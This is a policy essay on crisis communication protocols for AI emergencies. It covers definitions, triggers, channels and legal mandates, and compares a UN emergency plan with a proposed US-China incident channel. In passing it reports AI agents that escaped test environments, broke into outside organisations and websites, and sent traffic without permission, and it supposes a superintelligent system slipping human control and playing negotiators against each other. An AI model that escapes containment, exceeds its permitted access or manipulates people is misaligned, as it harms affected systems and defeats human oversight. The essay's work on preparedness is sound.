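# Crisis communication protocols for AI emergencies: who may speak, through which channels and under what legal authority

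## What an AI emergency is and what a communication protocol must settle

A crisis communication protocol for artificial intelligence (AI) emergencies sets out who warns whom when an AI system causes or threatens serious harm across borders. It specifies which office speaks, which channel it uses, which law allows it to speak, and what everyone must refrain from doing in the meantime. Governments have had such rules for nuclear accidents and epidemics for decades, but they have none for AI.

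The need for such rules is clearest in the first hours. Suppose that on a weekday morning card payments fail in two neighbouring countries, and ambulance crews in one of them start driving to wrong addresses. A hospital network finds an intruder in its systems. The intruder works faster than any human team could, so the hospital's security staff suspect an AI agent (a program that carries out long tasks on its own), but they cannot prove it. On another continent, engineers at a frontier developer (a company that builds some of the most capable general-purpose models) notice that a batch of agents has been sending traffic without permission, but they do not know where it went. The hospital's government has the outage reports and some old suspicions about a rival state. The developer's government has, at best, a phone call from the company's lawyers. None of these four parties can tell from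 its own information whether this is a fault, a crime, a foreign attack or a system that nobody controls.

Jon Truby, who works on AI law at the National University of Singapore, expects many AI emergencies to begin this way. In *The World Is Not Prepared for an AI Emergency*, published in TIME, he writes that the first signs would probably resemble "a generic outage or security failure", and that AI's role might emerge only later, if ever. There is also a structural reason why the developer and the victim know different things. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) applied a set of warning criteria to ten documented incidents and found that usually only developers can see a hazard before it does damage, while the people who could judge the damage cannot see what caused it. A desk exercise with ten cases cannot show how often this happens, but the reasoning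 holds regardless of the number of cases, because the developer has the logs and the victim has the broken systems. Such a scene is plausible after 2026, when, according to Small Wars Journal (2026), Anthropic's models broke into three outside organisations during tests and other laboratories reported possible rogue behaviour by their own models.

### Incident, emergency, crisis

People often use these three words for the same event. In May 2025, an explainer by Nguyen for The Future Society, a policy non-profit, distinguished them and, as Gomez and colleagues note, proposed crisis preparedness as an aim of AI governance. The distinction is useful because who gets called should depend on which word applies.

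An AI incident is an event in which the malfunction, misuse, theft or unexpected behaviour of an AI system causes harm or nearly does. It is an incident when a coding agent wipes a company's database, and also when an employee stops the agent just in time. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, has tried to standardise the term. Its *Stocktaking for the development of an AI incident definition* found that laws and databases differ on whether an incident requires actual harm or includes near misses, and called for a definition that is both precise and adaptable. For warning purposes near misses have to count, because a warning issued only after harm is confirmed can prevent little of it.

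An AI emergency is much rarer. Truby defines it as an extraordinary event that is caused by the development, use or malfunction of AI, risks severe harm across borders, and "outstrips any single country's capacity to cope". He adds that the definition must also cover events in which officials only suspect AI, or in which AI is one of several plausible causes. This addition is the most important part of the definition, because investigators often establish the cause last, and a government could otherwise withhold its suspicions for days without breaking the rules. The drawback is that governments will sometimes alarm each other over an ordinary software fault, which Truby would limit by having them agree in advance on what makes a suspicion credible.

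A strict reading of the capacity clause would exclude any event that the United States could handle alone, even one that overwhelmed a small neighbour. Under a sensible protocol, the test would be whether the event exceeds the capacity of a country it hits.

Researchers have paid particular attention to loss of control, in which an AI system acts outside its developer's authority and cannot readily be stopped. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) argues for dedicated response plans for it. But a stolen model in the hands of criminals, or two trading systems that amplify each other's errors, could also meet Truby's definition.

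"Crisis" is the least settled of the three terms. The Strategist, the commentary site of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, applies it whenever a frontier AI system is involved in a threat to public safety or national security, a definition so broad that one foiled plot might meet it. Chatham House, the British institute of international affairs, says that framing determines whether people understand an incident as an isolated failure or as a larger threat that calls for an exceptional response. The Future Society (2026) likewise writes of incidents that cascade into "severe, society-wide crises". On these accounts, a society is in crisis when people no longer know which messages to believe, governments suspect one another, and ministers turn to exceptional powers. An emergency need not become a crisis if warnings arrive and people believe them, but even a modest incident can become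 one if officials contradict each other for two days.

### Four flows of information

Much of the writing on preparedness conflates very different activities that are all described using the word "information". The Frontier Model Forum, an association of frontier developers, distinguished three of them in slides for a May 2026 workshop at NIST, the US standards institute. *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) compares them as follows.

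| Activity | Purpose | Timing | Direction | Key actors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information sharing | Learning and prevention | Continuous | Among all parties | Industry, researchers, government |
| Incident reporting | Awareness and oversight | After the incident, within a fixed period | One way, typically company to authority | Regulators, oversight bodies |
| Incident response | Containment and repair | Real time, from the moment someone identifies the incident | Two or more ways | Internal teams, affected parties |

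The table omits foreign governments and the general public, although most of an emergency protocol concerns them. It helps to sort the messages by sender and recipient instead, which gives four flows.

Incident reporting runs from company to government. The company has to report because it holds the logs, but it also has reasons to keep quiet, including liability, embarrassment and the value of its secrets. The rules therefore deal with duties, deadlines and confidentiality. According to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), authorities use the reports to help prevent repeat incidents, identify new risks, check whether safeguards work and help insurers set prices. Most of these uses are not urgent. In its slides, the Forum, an association whose members would have to meet the deadlines, warns against making them too short for thorough analysis. Truby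 wants countries and companies to exchange essential information "in minutes, not days". The two demands make sense for different documents. A company can send three lines at once ("we have lost track of these agents, here is what they had access to") and the full analysis in two weeks, provided that the law does not punish it for mistakes in the three lines.

A notification between governments is a formal warning that an incident has happened or may happen. A company cannot simply send it in the government's place. In *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, The Straits Times quotes Christopher LaRoche, a researcher who imagines AI agents getting into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure. He finds it unclear how either government would assure the other that "a deliberate attack was not underway". Such an assurance is useful only if it comes from an office that can commit the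 state and the recipient can tell that the message is genuine.

A public warning goes from an authority to the population, and its readers mostly want to know what to do, such as whether they can use their bank cards and whether to drive to hospital or wait. Including the detail that engineers in another government would need, such as the software flaw that the agents exploited, could do harm because it would also reach attackers. False messages will compete with the true one, so Truby asks governments to register trusted senders and prepare alert templates beforehand.

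The remaining flow, which the legal literature already discusses, is what people say to the AI system itself. In a second TIME article, which the Centre for International Law's *We Need a Plan for When Superintelligent AI Breaks Loose* summarises, Truby asks who could legitimately speak for humanity to a superintelligent system that had escaped control, and he proposes a single authorised channel. No such system has escaped, and nobody knows whether talking to one would help. The case for separate rules is that a clumsy message may merely offend a foreign ministry, while a system that can persuade and plan better than the people writing to it might exploit each message and could play one self-appointed negotiator against another. The rules for this flow therefore mainly concern who must not contact the system.

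### What a protocol has to fix

*Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) offers a good exercise for officials, which is to imagine that an unreleased frontier model copies itself onto rented cloud computers today. Who would detect it? Which agency would be responsible for the case, whom should it consult, and what legal powers would it need to stop the model? A government can answer these questions now, without forecasting whether or when such an event will happen. Turning them into rules for communication gives five things to settle.

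The trigger is the agreed condition that requires or permits a notification. A smoke detector, for example, sounds at a set density of smoke, so nobody has to decide whether the smell is serious. If it is too sensitive, the household removes the battery after repeated false alarms from burnt toast.

Someone then has to speak. When snow closes a school, the head teacher writes to the parents, even if the caretaker saw the snow first, because parents who receive three different accounts from three teachers will believe whichever suits them. After an AI incident, those who want to speak could include a chief executive, a cyber agency, a foreign ministry and a president who posts on social media.

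The channel is the route a message takes and a way to check who sent it. A bank customer who gets an alarming call, for example, is wise to check it by hanging up and dialing the number printed on the card. Truby wants governments to have authenticated analogue methods, such as radio, for when nobody can trust digital communications.

Lawyers use "mandate" to mean the legal power under which an office may speak, share information or give orders. A motorist who is first to see a landslide can warn other drivers but, unlike a police officer, has no power to close the road. Likewise, an agency can know every relevant fact about a runaway AI system and still lack the power to pass a company's secrets to a foreign government or order a data centre to shut down.

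Finally, red lines are acts that the protocol forbids outright. Office workers learn before any fire never to take the lift, because people reason poorly during one and the lift may seem sensible. An obvious candidate for an AI emergency would be a ban on knowingly false notifications.

All this has to be in place early because there may be no time later. *The need for crisis preparedness as an arm of AI governance*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that AI agents acting with little human involvement could turn a failure into a crisis much faster than in other fields. A pilot by Mengesha and colleagues gives tentative support for preparing early. For each scenario, they judged whether a government could use a given capability in time without having prepared it, and in the vast majority of cases they concluded that it could not. They rated only 13 of 65 capabilities, each at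 most twice, and call the numbers illustrative.

The same pilot suggests that warnings can get the right people to act but cannot stop an AI system by themselves. Mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked at or near the top under almost every rule for setting priorities. However, mobilising institutions was judged to decide the outcome by itself in 4 per cent of scenarios, compared with 32 per cent for containing the AI system where it was deployed.

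### Where matters stand in December 2026

Companies' duty to report incidents is the most developed part of AI emergency communication. The Future Society counts three jurisdictions with AI incident reporting laws: California, New York and the European Union, though New York's act does not take effect until 1 January 2027. The organisation adds that "reporting is not response", since the United States has no federal plan for responding when a system crosses a dangerous threshold. China started with emergency planning instead. Its National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. According to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025), the authorities are thinking of catastrophes worse than ordinary software failures.

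In September 2026 Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in principle to "establish a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents", in the Chinese foreign ministry's words. Stephen Wu, an investor quoted in The Straits Times, raised two open questions: whether the text defines an incident, which would trigger use of the channel, and who would speak at each end. In November the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, still described the channel as something the two countries were creating, according to a Russian-language dispatch by the Azerbaijani news agency Report (2026). When the presidents met again on 19 November, Xi called for more communication on AI safety risks, but Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) does not mention a working channel.

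No multilateral protocol is in force. Chatham House writes that the UN's Office on Digital and Emerging Technology "could develop" one for cross-border AI incidents. Political conditions for this are poor. Trump has said he opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, as VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports.

There are three competing proposals for filling the gap. Truby wants one emergency plan under the United Nations, arguing that an AI emergency "will not respect alliances" and that countries without advanced AI need help too. Others would begin with a direct channel between the two leading AI powers, as Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue in *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking*. The third proposal is to start with national reporting laws and the contact networks that governments already run, because American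 and Chinese companies do not currently supply the information that any channel would have to carry, as Lee and Hedlin point out in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA*.

The positions are closer than their advocates' headlines suggest. Truby also asks every country to name a 24-hour contact point and to review its emergency powers now. The advocates disagree mainly about what to build first and whether a rule that binds only one or two governments is useful to the rest.

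## The case for one emergency plan under the United Nations

Truby argued for a UN plan in his two TIME articles, from December 2025 and spring 2026. He chairs the International Law Association's committee on AI and technology law, according to the NUS Centre for International Law's *ILA Executive Council approves new ILA Committee* (2025). He looks for rules from other disasters that governments could reuse, and thinks that governments "already possess the legal tools" and mainly need to agree how and when to use them.

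### How the plan would work

Suppose again that card payments fail in two countries and a hospital finds an intruder in its network. Under Truby's plan, officials there would compare what they know with common triggers and a basic severity scale, both agreed in advance. If a credible suspicion met one of the triggers, their country's contact point would alert a global coordinator, who would quickly convene governments with support from technical experts, police and disaster specialists.

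The developer on the other continent would meanwhile have told its own government about the missing agents. Truby wants national reporting systems to be interoperable, so that officials in one country can use a report from another without converting it into their own categories. The coordinator could then compare the two accounts the same morning. If the intruder might be reading or forging digital messages, everyone would switch to authenticated radio. The last element is a written list of measures to contain the damage and keep services going. Truby's examples are slowing high-risk AI services and switching critical infrastructure to manual control. For the ambulances, manual control might mean a dispatcher using a paper map.

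Under the plan, governments would prepare for emergencies in advance. They would name a contact point, register trusted senders, check that their emergency powers cover AI infrastructure, and hold joint exercises that rehearse waves of disinformation, model failures and outages in several sectors. Truby also wants them to move early to post-quantum cryptography (encryption designed to withstand future quantum computers), so that they don't have to replace their encryption during an attack. A government can do most of this without any UN decision, and would be better prepared even if the international plan were never adopted.

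Truby leaves the most contentious details open. He does not define severity levels, say which UN office would supply the coordinator, or explain what happens if a government ignores the coordinator's call. Severity levels alone would be hard to define. Seismologists can rate an earthquake by the energy it released, but an AI agent that has so far only copied files may do nothing more, or may shut down a power grid that afternoon. A scale based only on damage already done would understate the danger, so officials would also have to consider which systems the agent can reach.

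### Joining existing treaties together

Truby would combine working parts of existing treaties, and says he is not calling for "a new global super agency". The International Health Regulations let the World Health Organization (WHO) declare a global emergency and coordinate the response. Nuclear accident treaties require states to warn others quickly when radiation could cross a border. Telecommunications agreements remove legal obstacles to emergency satellite equipment, and cybercrime conventions give police forces foreign contacts they can reach at any hour.

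These precedents show that governments can agree on such rules, even with rivals, but not that the rules already cover AI. If an AI agent breaks into a hospital on nobody's instructions, it releases no radiation, and the police may find no criminal behind it. Governments would therefore need at least one new text, however short, to extend the duties to AI emergencies. According to the Centre for International Law's summary, Truby's second article relies on general principles of international law, including due diligence and the prevention of transboundary harm, which do not depend on the technology involved. These principles offer a partial answer because they support a duty to act, but they do not set a deadline or provide a contact number.

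### Why the United Nations

Truby's argument that an AI emergency will not be confined by alliances is stronger now than when he made it, because rival groups of states have been growing. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that by the summer of 2026, Pax Silica, an American-led initiative on supply chains for chips and AI, had 24 signatories, and 29 countries had signed the agreement to establish China's World AI Cooperation Organization. Neither is a warning system, but if each group built its own, a country in one could be the last to learn about an incident that began in the other, and a country in neither might not hear at all. A direct line between Washington and Beijing would not solve this problem, because it would leave out other affected countries such as Australia. In September 2026 Australia's prime minister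 disclosed that an OpenAI agent had got into a government website in June, according to The Indian Express' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*.

A warning is also of little use to a government with nobody to act on it. High-income countries have about 500 incident response teams and low-income countries have six, according to UN figures in Mediafax's *Omenirea trebuie să păstreze controlul asupra propriei lumi*. Truby expects a UN mechanism to provide technical help, so that a few major powers do not carry the whole burden. Chatham House suggests this help could include regional crisis hubs and shared forensic facilities for states that cannot afford their own.

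His remaining reasons concern legitimacy. Containment could mean slowing or cutting off services used by billions of people, most of whom cannot vote in the country that gives the order. Truby therefore wants extraordinary powers to be "lawful, proportionate, and reviewable". The UN makes a similar case for its own AI meetings. According to IT-Online's *UN calls for safe and inclusive AI that benefits all* (2026), it argues that the countries most exposed to AI's consequences have had the least say in the rules, and that every government has an equal seat at the UN. This is a good argument for letting the UN set the limits in advance, but it is weaker on enforcement because Truby does not name a body that would review an order to cut off a service.

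### Agreements drafted before the crisis

Scientists proposed emergency agreements before Truby did. In September 2024, Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton, Andrew Yao and other leading researchers met in Venice as part of the International Dialogues on AI Safety. According to *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks*, their statement called for international emergency preparedness agreements, under which national AI safety authorities would meet and commit to model registration, incident reporting, contingency plans and tripwires (warning signs that oblige someone to act). The Venice group relied on national authorities working together, while Truby proposes a central coordinator. The group's approach could also start earlier, because a tripwire can be triggered while a model is still in the laboratory.

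A framework convention could give such agreements a legal basis. The Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank, has proposed one for AI. Under such a treaty, states first agree on general aims and later negotiate detailed duties in protocols. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) cites the framework conventions on climate change and tobacco, along with treaties on aviation, health, and safety at sea. States can join early because the first text commits them to little. This is a drawback for emergencies, because states would have no duty to warn one another until they had agreed on a notification protocol. The Kyoto Protocol came five years after the 1992 climate convention.

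*Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a Chatham House paper by Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026), starts from the gloomier assumption that rapid progress may become politically possible only in a crisis. It calls for governments to have "off-the-shelf" treaties ready for that moment. Its model is the Kigali Amendment of 2016, which phases down hydrofluorocarbons, greenhouse gases used in cooling. A full draft existed years before adoption was politically possible, and agreement then came relatively quickly.

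Chatham House proposes that states settle the scope, main obligations and wording of a draft for AI now, and leave the hardest questions, such as enforcement and funding, until approval. The draft would be modular, so governments could pick the parts that fit the crisis, and would include agreed triggers. For example, evidence that AI was being used to design biological weapons could activate a protocol for reporting threats. The paper's case studies of the 2007–08 financial crisis, the WannaCry ransomware attacks and COVID-19 suggest that a crisis produces better rules when institutions and monitoring already exist, and that attempts to build them from scratch afterwards are likely to fail. Three cases from other fields cannot prove that this holds for AI, but they are evidence against waiting for a crisis.

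An emergency plan is worth drafting early because drafting costs little and political openings can be short. Sceptics doubt that early drafting achieves much. Leicht, in *The Early Death of International AI Governance*, recalls that the naval arms race continued after the First World War despite its cost and every reasonable argument against it. It paused in 1922, when Britain could no longer afford it and the United States had little need for more ships. *Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026) likewise holds that major change in global institutions "requires crisis". Both may be right about when governments sign, but that is still a reason to have a draft ready. The greater danger is that a draft on AI goes out of date faster than one on refrigerants, which is why the modules matter.

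### What the UN's AI bodies could do in an emergency

The UN has two new AI bodies, and neither has an emergency role in published accounts of its mandate. One of them, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, is a forum for governments, companies and researchers. It first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, with more than 4,200 participants from nearly 170 states. EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), a legal analysis, found that participants said very little about a forum that could keep AI from becoming a risk to peace or security. The Dialogue meets again in New York in May 2027. Its current mandate ends with that session, according to participants in a discussion summarised by Tanner and colleagues.

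In the consultations before Geneva, governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. This is a problem for Truby, because the states he most wants to help are asking mainly for access to the technology and the skills to use it. An emergency plan might interest them more if it included trained response teams, which would also be useful in ordinary cyberattacks.

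The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a group of 40 experts, presented its first report in Geneva. Its co-chairs, Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa, made no policy recommendations because they feared this would politicise its evidence. According to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), the panel described in September how OpenAI agents had broken out of their test environments and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July. An account that comes two months after an incident is too late to serve as a warning, but it helps people learn from what happened. Chatham House names the panel as a possible host for audits of how well crisis prevention worked.

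That leaves the UN's permanent offices. Chatham House suggests that the Office on Digital and Emerging Technology write a protocol for cross-border incidents, which the UN could adopt as its own procedure without waiting for states to agree. The protocol could set out how UN staff should respond when a government contacts them, but it could not oblige governments to do so. António Guterres, the outgoing Secretary-General, wants something broader. At a summit in Bridgetown, Barbados, in November 2026, he called on states to start discussing a multilateral AI Risk Management Framework, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*. He wants it in place by next year, with independent oversight, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks*. The summit did not aim at a treaty, and the UN's technology envoy, Amandeep Singh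 Gill, described the framework as a way to help each country build its own means of assessing and managing risks. The framework could eventually include emergency rules, but Guterres's successor will have to pursue it.

### Slowness, expertise and refusal

Even sympathetic authors think the UN deliberates too slowly for an emergency. Chatham House says this about consensus-based forums in general, and would use them to develop a common language that diplomats can draw on in private when a crisis comes. Under Truby's plan, states debate the triggers beforehand so that the coordinator can act on them in an emergency without a new debate. The states still have to agree on the triggers, but they could start with a smaller group. Annalena Baerbock, then president of the General Assembly, said in July that governments need not wait for a structure "that all 193 member states agree in common", as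 Donmez (2026) reports in *UN urges faster action to protect children from AI harm*. She was talking about protecting children, but the same approach would work for a list of contact points.

Technical expertise would be harder for the UN to assemble at short notice, because the people who can examine a misbehaving frontier model work mostly for its developer or for national AI safety institutes. Some of these institutes have agreements with developers that give them access other institutions lack. Chatham House therefore thinks that cross-border response teams should begin in the institutes' international network, among allies that already share intelligence. This is more practical than hiring a UN technical staff, but it would leave out many of the countries Truby wanted to help by choosing the UN. The two could perhaps divide the work, with the UN keeping the contact list and passing on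 warnings while the institutes examine the models. WHO similarly convenes outside medical experts during outbreaks.

The most serious obstacle is that the United States does not want the UN in this role. Carnegie Endowment (2026) sees the UN's ambitions as hindered by rivalry between the United States and China and by private companies' hold on most AI capabilities. The companies themselves have asked for international help. On 23 September 2026, the Security Council held its first meeting on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for international reporting of serious incidents, and China's ambassador, Fu Cong, called for emergency response mechanisms (Hürriyet Daily News, *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules*, 2026). OpenAI's Sam Altman wanted secure channels for sharing information about emerging threats (Xinhua, *UN meeting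 calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI*, 2026). The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, replied that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". The United States can also veto any Council resolution that would make a plan binding.

Resistance extends beyond the United States. *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that on 25 November, after objections from the United States and the European Union, a UN committee voted 79 to 57, with 47 abstentions, to approve a draft affirming the UN's role in convening countries to discuss non-military AI. Countries that opposed the draft may still support emergency planning. France, an EU member, had convened the Security Council meeting, where its foreign minister called for an international framework. But states that cannot agree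 on who should host a discussion are unlikely to agree soon to a binding duty to notify.

Supporters of a UN plan can reply that a duty to warn is not regulation, because it would not tell companies what to build or require anyone to get a licence. Truby also leaves emergency powers with national governments. American policy gives this reply some support. In the same week that Kratsios rejected global governance, his government agreed in principle to exchange warnings about AI incidents with China. But that agreement is with one rival and outside the UN. Without the United States, a UN coordinator would have no assured access to reports from OpenAI or Anthropic, whose agents caused some of the most serious known incidents of 2026.

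## The case for a direct channel between the United States and China

A UN coordinator would depend on Washington for news about American models. Supporters of a direct channel would start with the two governments most likely to hear such news first. In *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, Elmgren and Koh preview research by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank. They would limit the channel to the United States and China, at least initially, because the two countries lead in frontier AI and because a channel with fewer parties is easier to coordinate and has fewer competing agendas. They also worry about misinterpretation. If an American AI agent got into a Chinese power company, Beijing would have more reason to suspect an attack than Ottawa would if the same thing happened in Canada, and a mistaken Chinese response could do more damage.

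### From the Cold War hotline to an AI line

*The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline* (Ruhl, 2024) appeared a few weeks after American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI, in Geneva in May 2024. Ruhl modeled his proposal on two agreements between the United States and the Soviet Union. The Hotline Agreement of 1963 followed the Cuban missile crisis, when Soviet diplomats in Washington still handed their messages to a telegraph runner. Their ambassador later recalled praying that the runner would not stop on the way. The Accidents Measures Agreement of 1971 dealt with what to say on the line. It emphasized accidents with nuclear weapons but also covered warnings of planned missile launches.

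Ruhl wanted both parts for AI, covering civilian and military systems. He suggested that each country could notify the other of accidents, major training runs and new military systems that use AI. In one of his scenarios, an American drone loses contact with its swarm in the South China Sea, and the US military wants to tell China that the drone's actions are unintended. In another, China learns that a leading laboratory in a third country has trained a system that is amassing money on the world's stock markets and trying to get into critical infrastructure. The line would help Washington and Beijing act together in that case, but someone would still have to contact the third country separately.

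The idea had some support on both sides. A US commission on AI and national security had suggested an agreement on incidents with autonomous systems, modelled on the 1972 US-Soviet Incidents at Sea Agreement. Zhou Bo, a senior colonel in the Chinese army, had pointed to the same agreement as a model for managing the rivalry with the United States.

Ruhl would also have accepted a cheaper option, an explicit agreement to discuss AI incidents on the existing hotlines. Elmgren and Koh doubt this would work. The existing lines lack people who can judge how serious an AI incident is, and the two governments have no shared definitions or procedures for such incidents. A call on the Defense Telephone Link between the two militaries requires 48 hours' notice, by which time an AI agent could have done most of its damage. China has also left such lines unanswered during political crises.

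### How the IAPS channel would work

Elmgren and Koh propose a limited channel for civilian offices to exchange technical facts about urgent AI incidents. Neither government would have to send anything or take any action after a message arrived.

They define an AI incident more narrowly than most databases do, as a discrete event in which malfunction, compromise, misuse or unexpected behaviour of an AI system endangers life or property and requires an urgent, large-scale response. This is closer to an emergency in Truby's sense than to a coding agent that wipes a database. The definition covers the theft of model weights (the files that contain a trained model) by criminals who spread them across the world, but not a model that slowly gets worse at its job.

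Suppose an American developer loses track of some AI agents, and a few of them enter a hospital network in Shanghai. The developer tells the US government, whose experts describe what the agents can do, which systems they have probably reached and how to block them. An American office sends this description to its Chinese counterpart, where technical staff compare it with the activity on the hospital's network. If it matches, the hospital can start blocking the agents the same morning, and Chinese security officials have a reason to think the intrusion was an accident.

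The channel would exclude attribution, intelligence exchange and arguments about AI governance. Elmgren and Koh would send incidents that are clearly hostile and the work of a state through other mechanisms. Excluding attribution is sensible because accusations would soon crowd out most other messages. Applied too literally, though, the rule would remove the most useful sentence from the message about the hospital, namely that the agents are American and nobody ordered them to go there. The rule should therefore bar accusations but still let a government admit its own country's connection to an incident.

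The two offices would also exchange information when nothing is wrong. Kelly and colleagues at the Institute for Security and Technology, a non-profit, likewise say in the title of their post that Washington and Beijing "need a habit of talking". Through routine exchanges, staff at each end would learn whether the other side understands the template and whether a telephone number has stopped working. They would also learn what an ordinary message looks like, and a real warning would be less likely to be the first message they have ever received.

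Three tiers would govern when the two sides use the channel and how it operates. Elmgren and Koh do not describe the tiers in their preview, but they draw on the Frontier Model Forum's distinction between information sharing, incident reporting and incident response. On that basis, the tiers might be routine exchanges, a warning about a specific incident, and continuous contact while engineers contain it. The third would need the most preparation because it requires people who can stay in contact for days.

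If the channel is voluntary, a government that is embarrassed about an incident can stay silent, and it will be most embarrassed when the incident is serious. Elmgren and Koh accept this drawback because a channel without enforceable commitments is easier to agree on. They still want formal recognition, provisions for renewal and lasting funding, so that the channel doesn't depend on the enthusiasm of the officials who set it up.

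### Which offices would run it

Elmgren and Koh suggest that the State Department lead on the American side, with support from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The State Department already hosts the US end of the Nuclear Risk Reduction Center, which exchanges notifications about nuclear weapons, and its new Bureau of Emerging Threats is expected to deal with AI models that have advanced cyber capabilities. CAISI is the government's main point of contact with frontier developers and has agreements with major laboratories to evaluate models before release. The nuclear centre has a diplomat as director and a senior military officer as deputy. An AI centre could similarly have a director from the State Department and a deputy from CAISI.

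In China, the Foreign Ministry is the natural counterpart for diplomats, but it lacks technical expertise. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's lead AI regulator, has that expertise and is close to the political leadership. Elmgren and Koh propose pairing the two or letting the regulator lead. The regulator is also a Communist Party body under another name, so they advise that it take part as a state body.

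They want civilian hosts because military contacts are often the first to be cut when relations worsen. China cancelled several military dialogues after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan in 2022. They also want warnings to reach technical staff without first going through political officials. That is right for a list of compromised servers but less suitable for an assurance that no attack is under way, which a government will believe only from someone who can answer for the armed forces. The channel would need a quick way to bring in such a person.

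### A standing dialogue around the channel

A channel also needs somebody to write its definitions and review how it worked. In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, another IAPS report, Godek and Elmgren propose a permanent body for this called AIRID. It would develop shared definitions, exchange information routinely, set up notification procedures and hold consultations after an incident. A coordinating group led by appointed representatives would oversee subgroups of technical officials, industry representatives and cybersecurity specialists. The two countries would introduce the structure in phases.

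Godek and Elmgren adapt the format from the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, under which the two armed forces discuss safety at sea. They conclude from such precedents that Washington and Beijing can keep a dialogue going when meetings are regular, the scope is narrow and both sides see some practical or strategic value in them. AIRID would meet regularly by design. Keeping its scope narrow would be harder because the plan includes both military and civilian subgroups. Existing defence channels would handle military AI in the physical world, such as drones and ships, which would keep some of the most sensitive matters out of the incident channel.

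The review after an incident may be the most valuable of the four functions. A government that receives a vague warning during an emergency has little time to complain about it. A month later, the two sides can go through the messages together and agree on what was missing.

### What the two governments have agreed

The two countries had already made one narrow agreement on AI. In Lima in November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments published this, according to Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes*.

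Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026 produced a general commitment to what the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026) calls "a constructive relationship of strategic stability". Elmgren and Koh recount that officials afterwards described three different things on AI. China's Foreign Ministry announced a dialogue between the governments, and Trump mentioned guardrails. Treasury Secretary Bessent spoke of a "protocol" to keep powerful models away from non-state actors, and expected discussions to start within four to eight weeks.

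The incident channel took shape shortly before Xi's visit to Washington on 23–25 September. The two countries' trade negotiators also discussed AI, and China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) describes their talks as "candid, in-depth and constructive exchanges". *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Bessent focused on creating the channel in these meetings. The Arabic-language news site Arab48 (2026) reported that the risks discussed included uncontrolled agents and cyberattacks by non-state actors. In a post published at the end of the summit, Kelly and colleagues wrote that it had finished without a formal AI agreement. The White House released its account of the outcomes late that night, and the Chinese State Council released its own on Saturday.

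*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both texts, which match almost sentence for sentence but have notable differences.

| | White House | Chinese State Council |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogue | The two countries "established" a U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | The two sides agree on establishing a China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI | To exchange views on risks and benefits related to AI |
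| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Incident channel | Agreed to establish one for "SI incidents" | Agreed to establish one for "AI incidents" |

Super intelligence is Trump's preferred name for AI in general, so the two texts probably refer to the same events. The White House said the leaders had agreed to use the term, The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) reports. Beijing replied only that it "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline*. But most researchers use "superintelligence" for systems far more capable than people, and no such system exists. A one-line definition would prevent an official from reading the American text that way and deciding that the channel doesn't cover an ordinary AI agent breaking into a hospital's computers.

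The governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). This fits the IAPS advice to keep the military line separate, although neither government has explained how that line would connect to the AI channel.

Bessent described the plan again in a speech in New York on 10 November. He expected the two countries to exchange good practice in testing advanced models before release, and said the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). In the Russian translation of the speech carried by Report, each country would quickly notify the other of serious incidents involving its own models. If the plan works that way, it would help the hospital in Shanghai only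 when the Americans already know that their agents are missing. China would also need a way to ask about an intruder of unknown origin.

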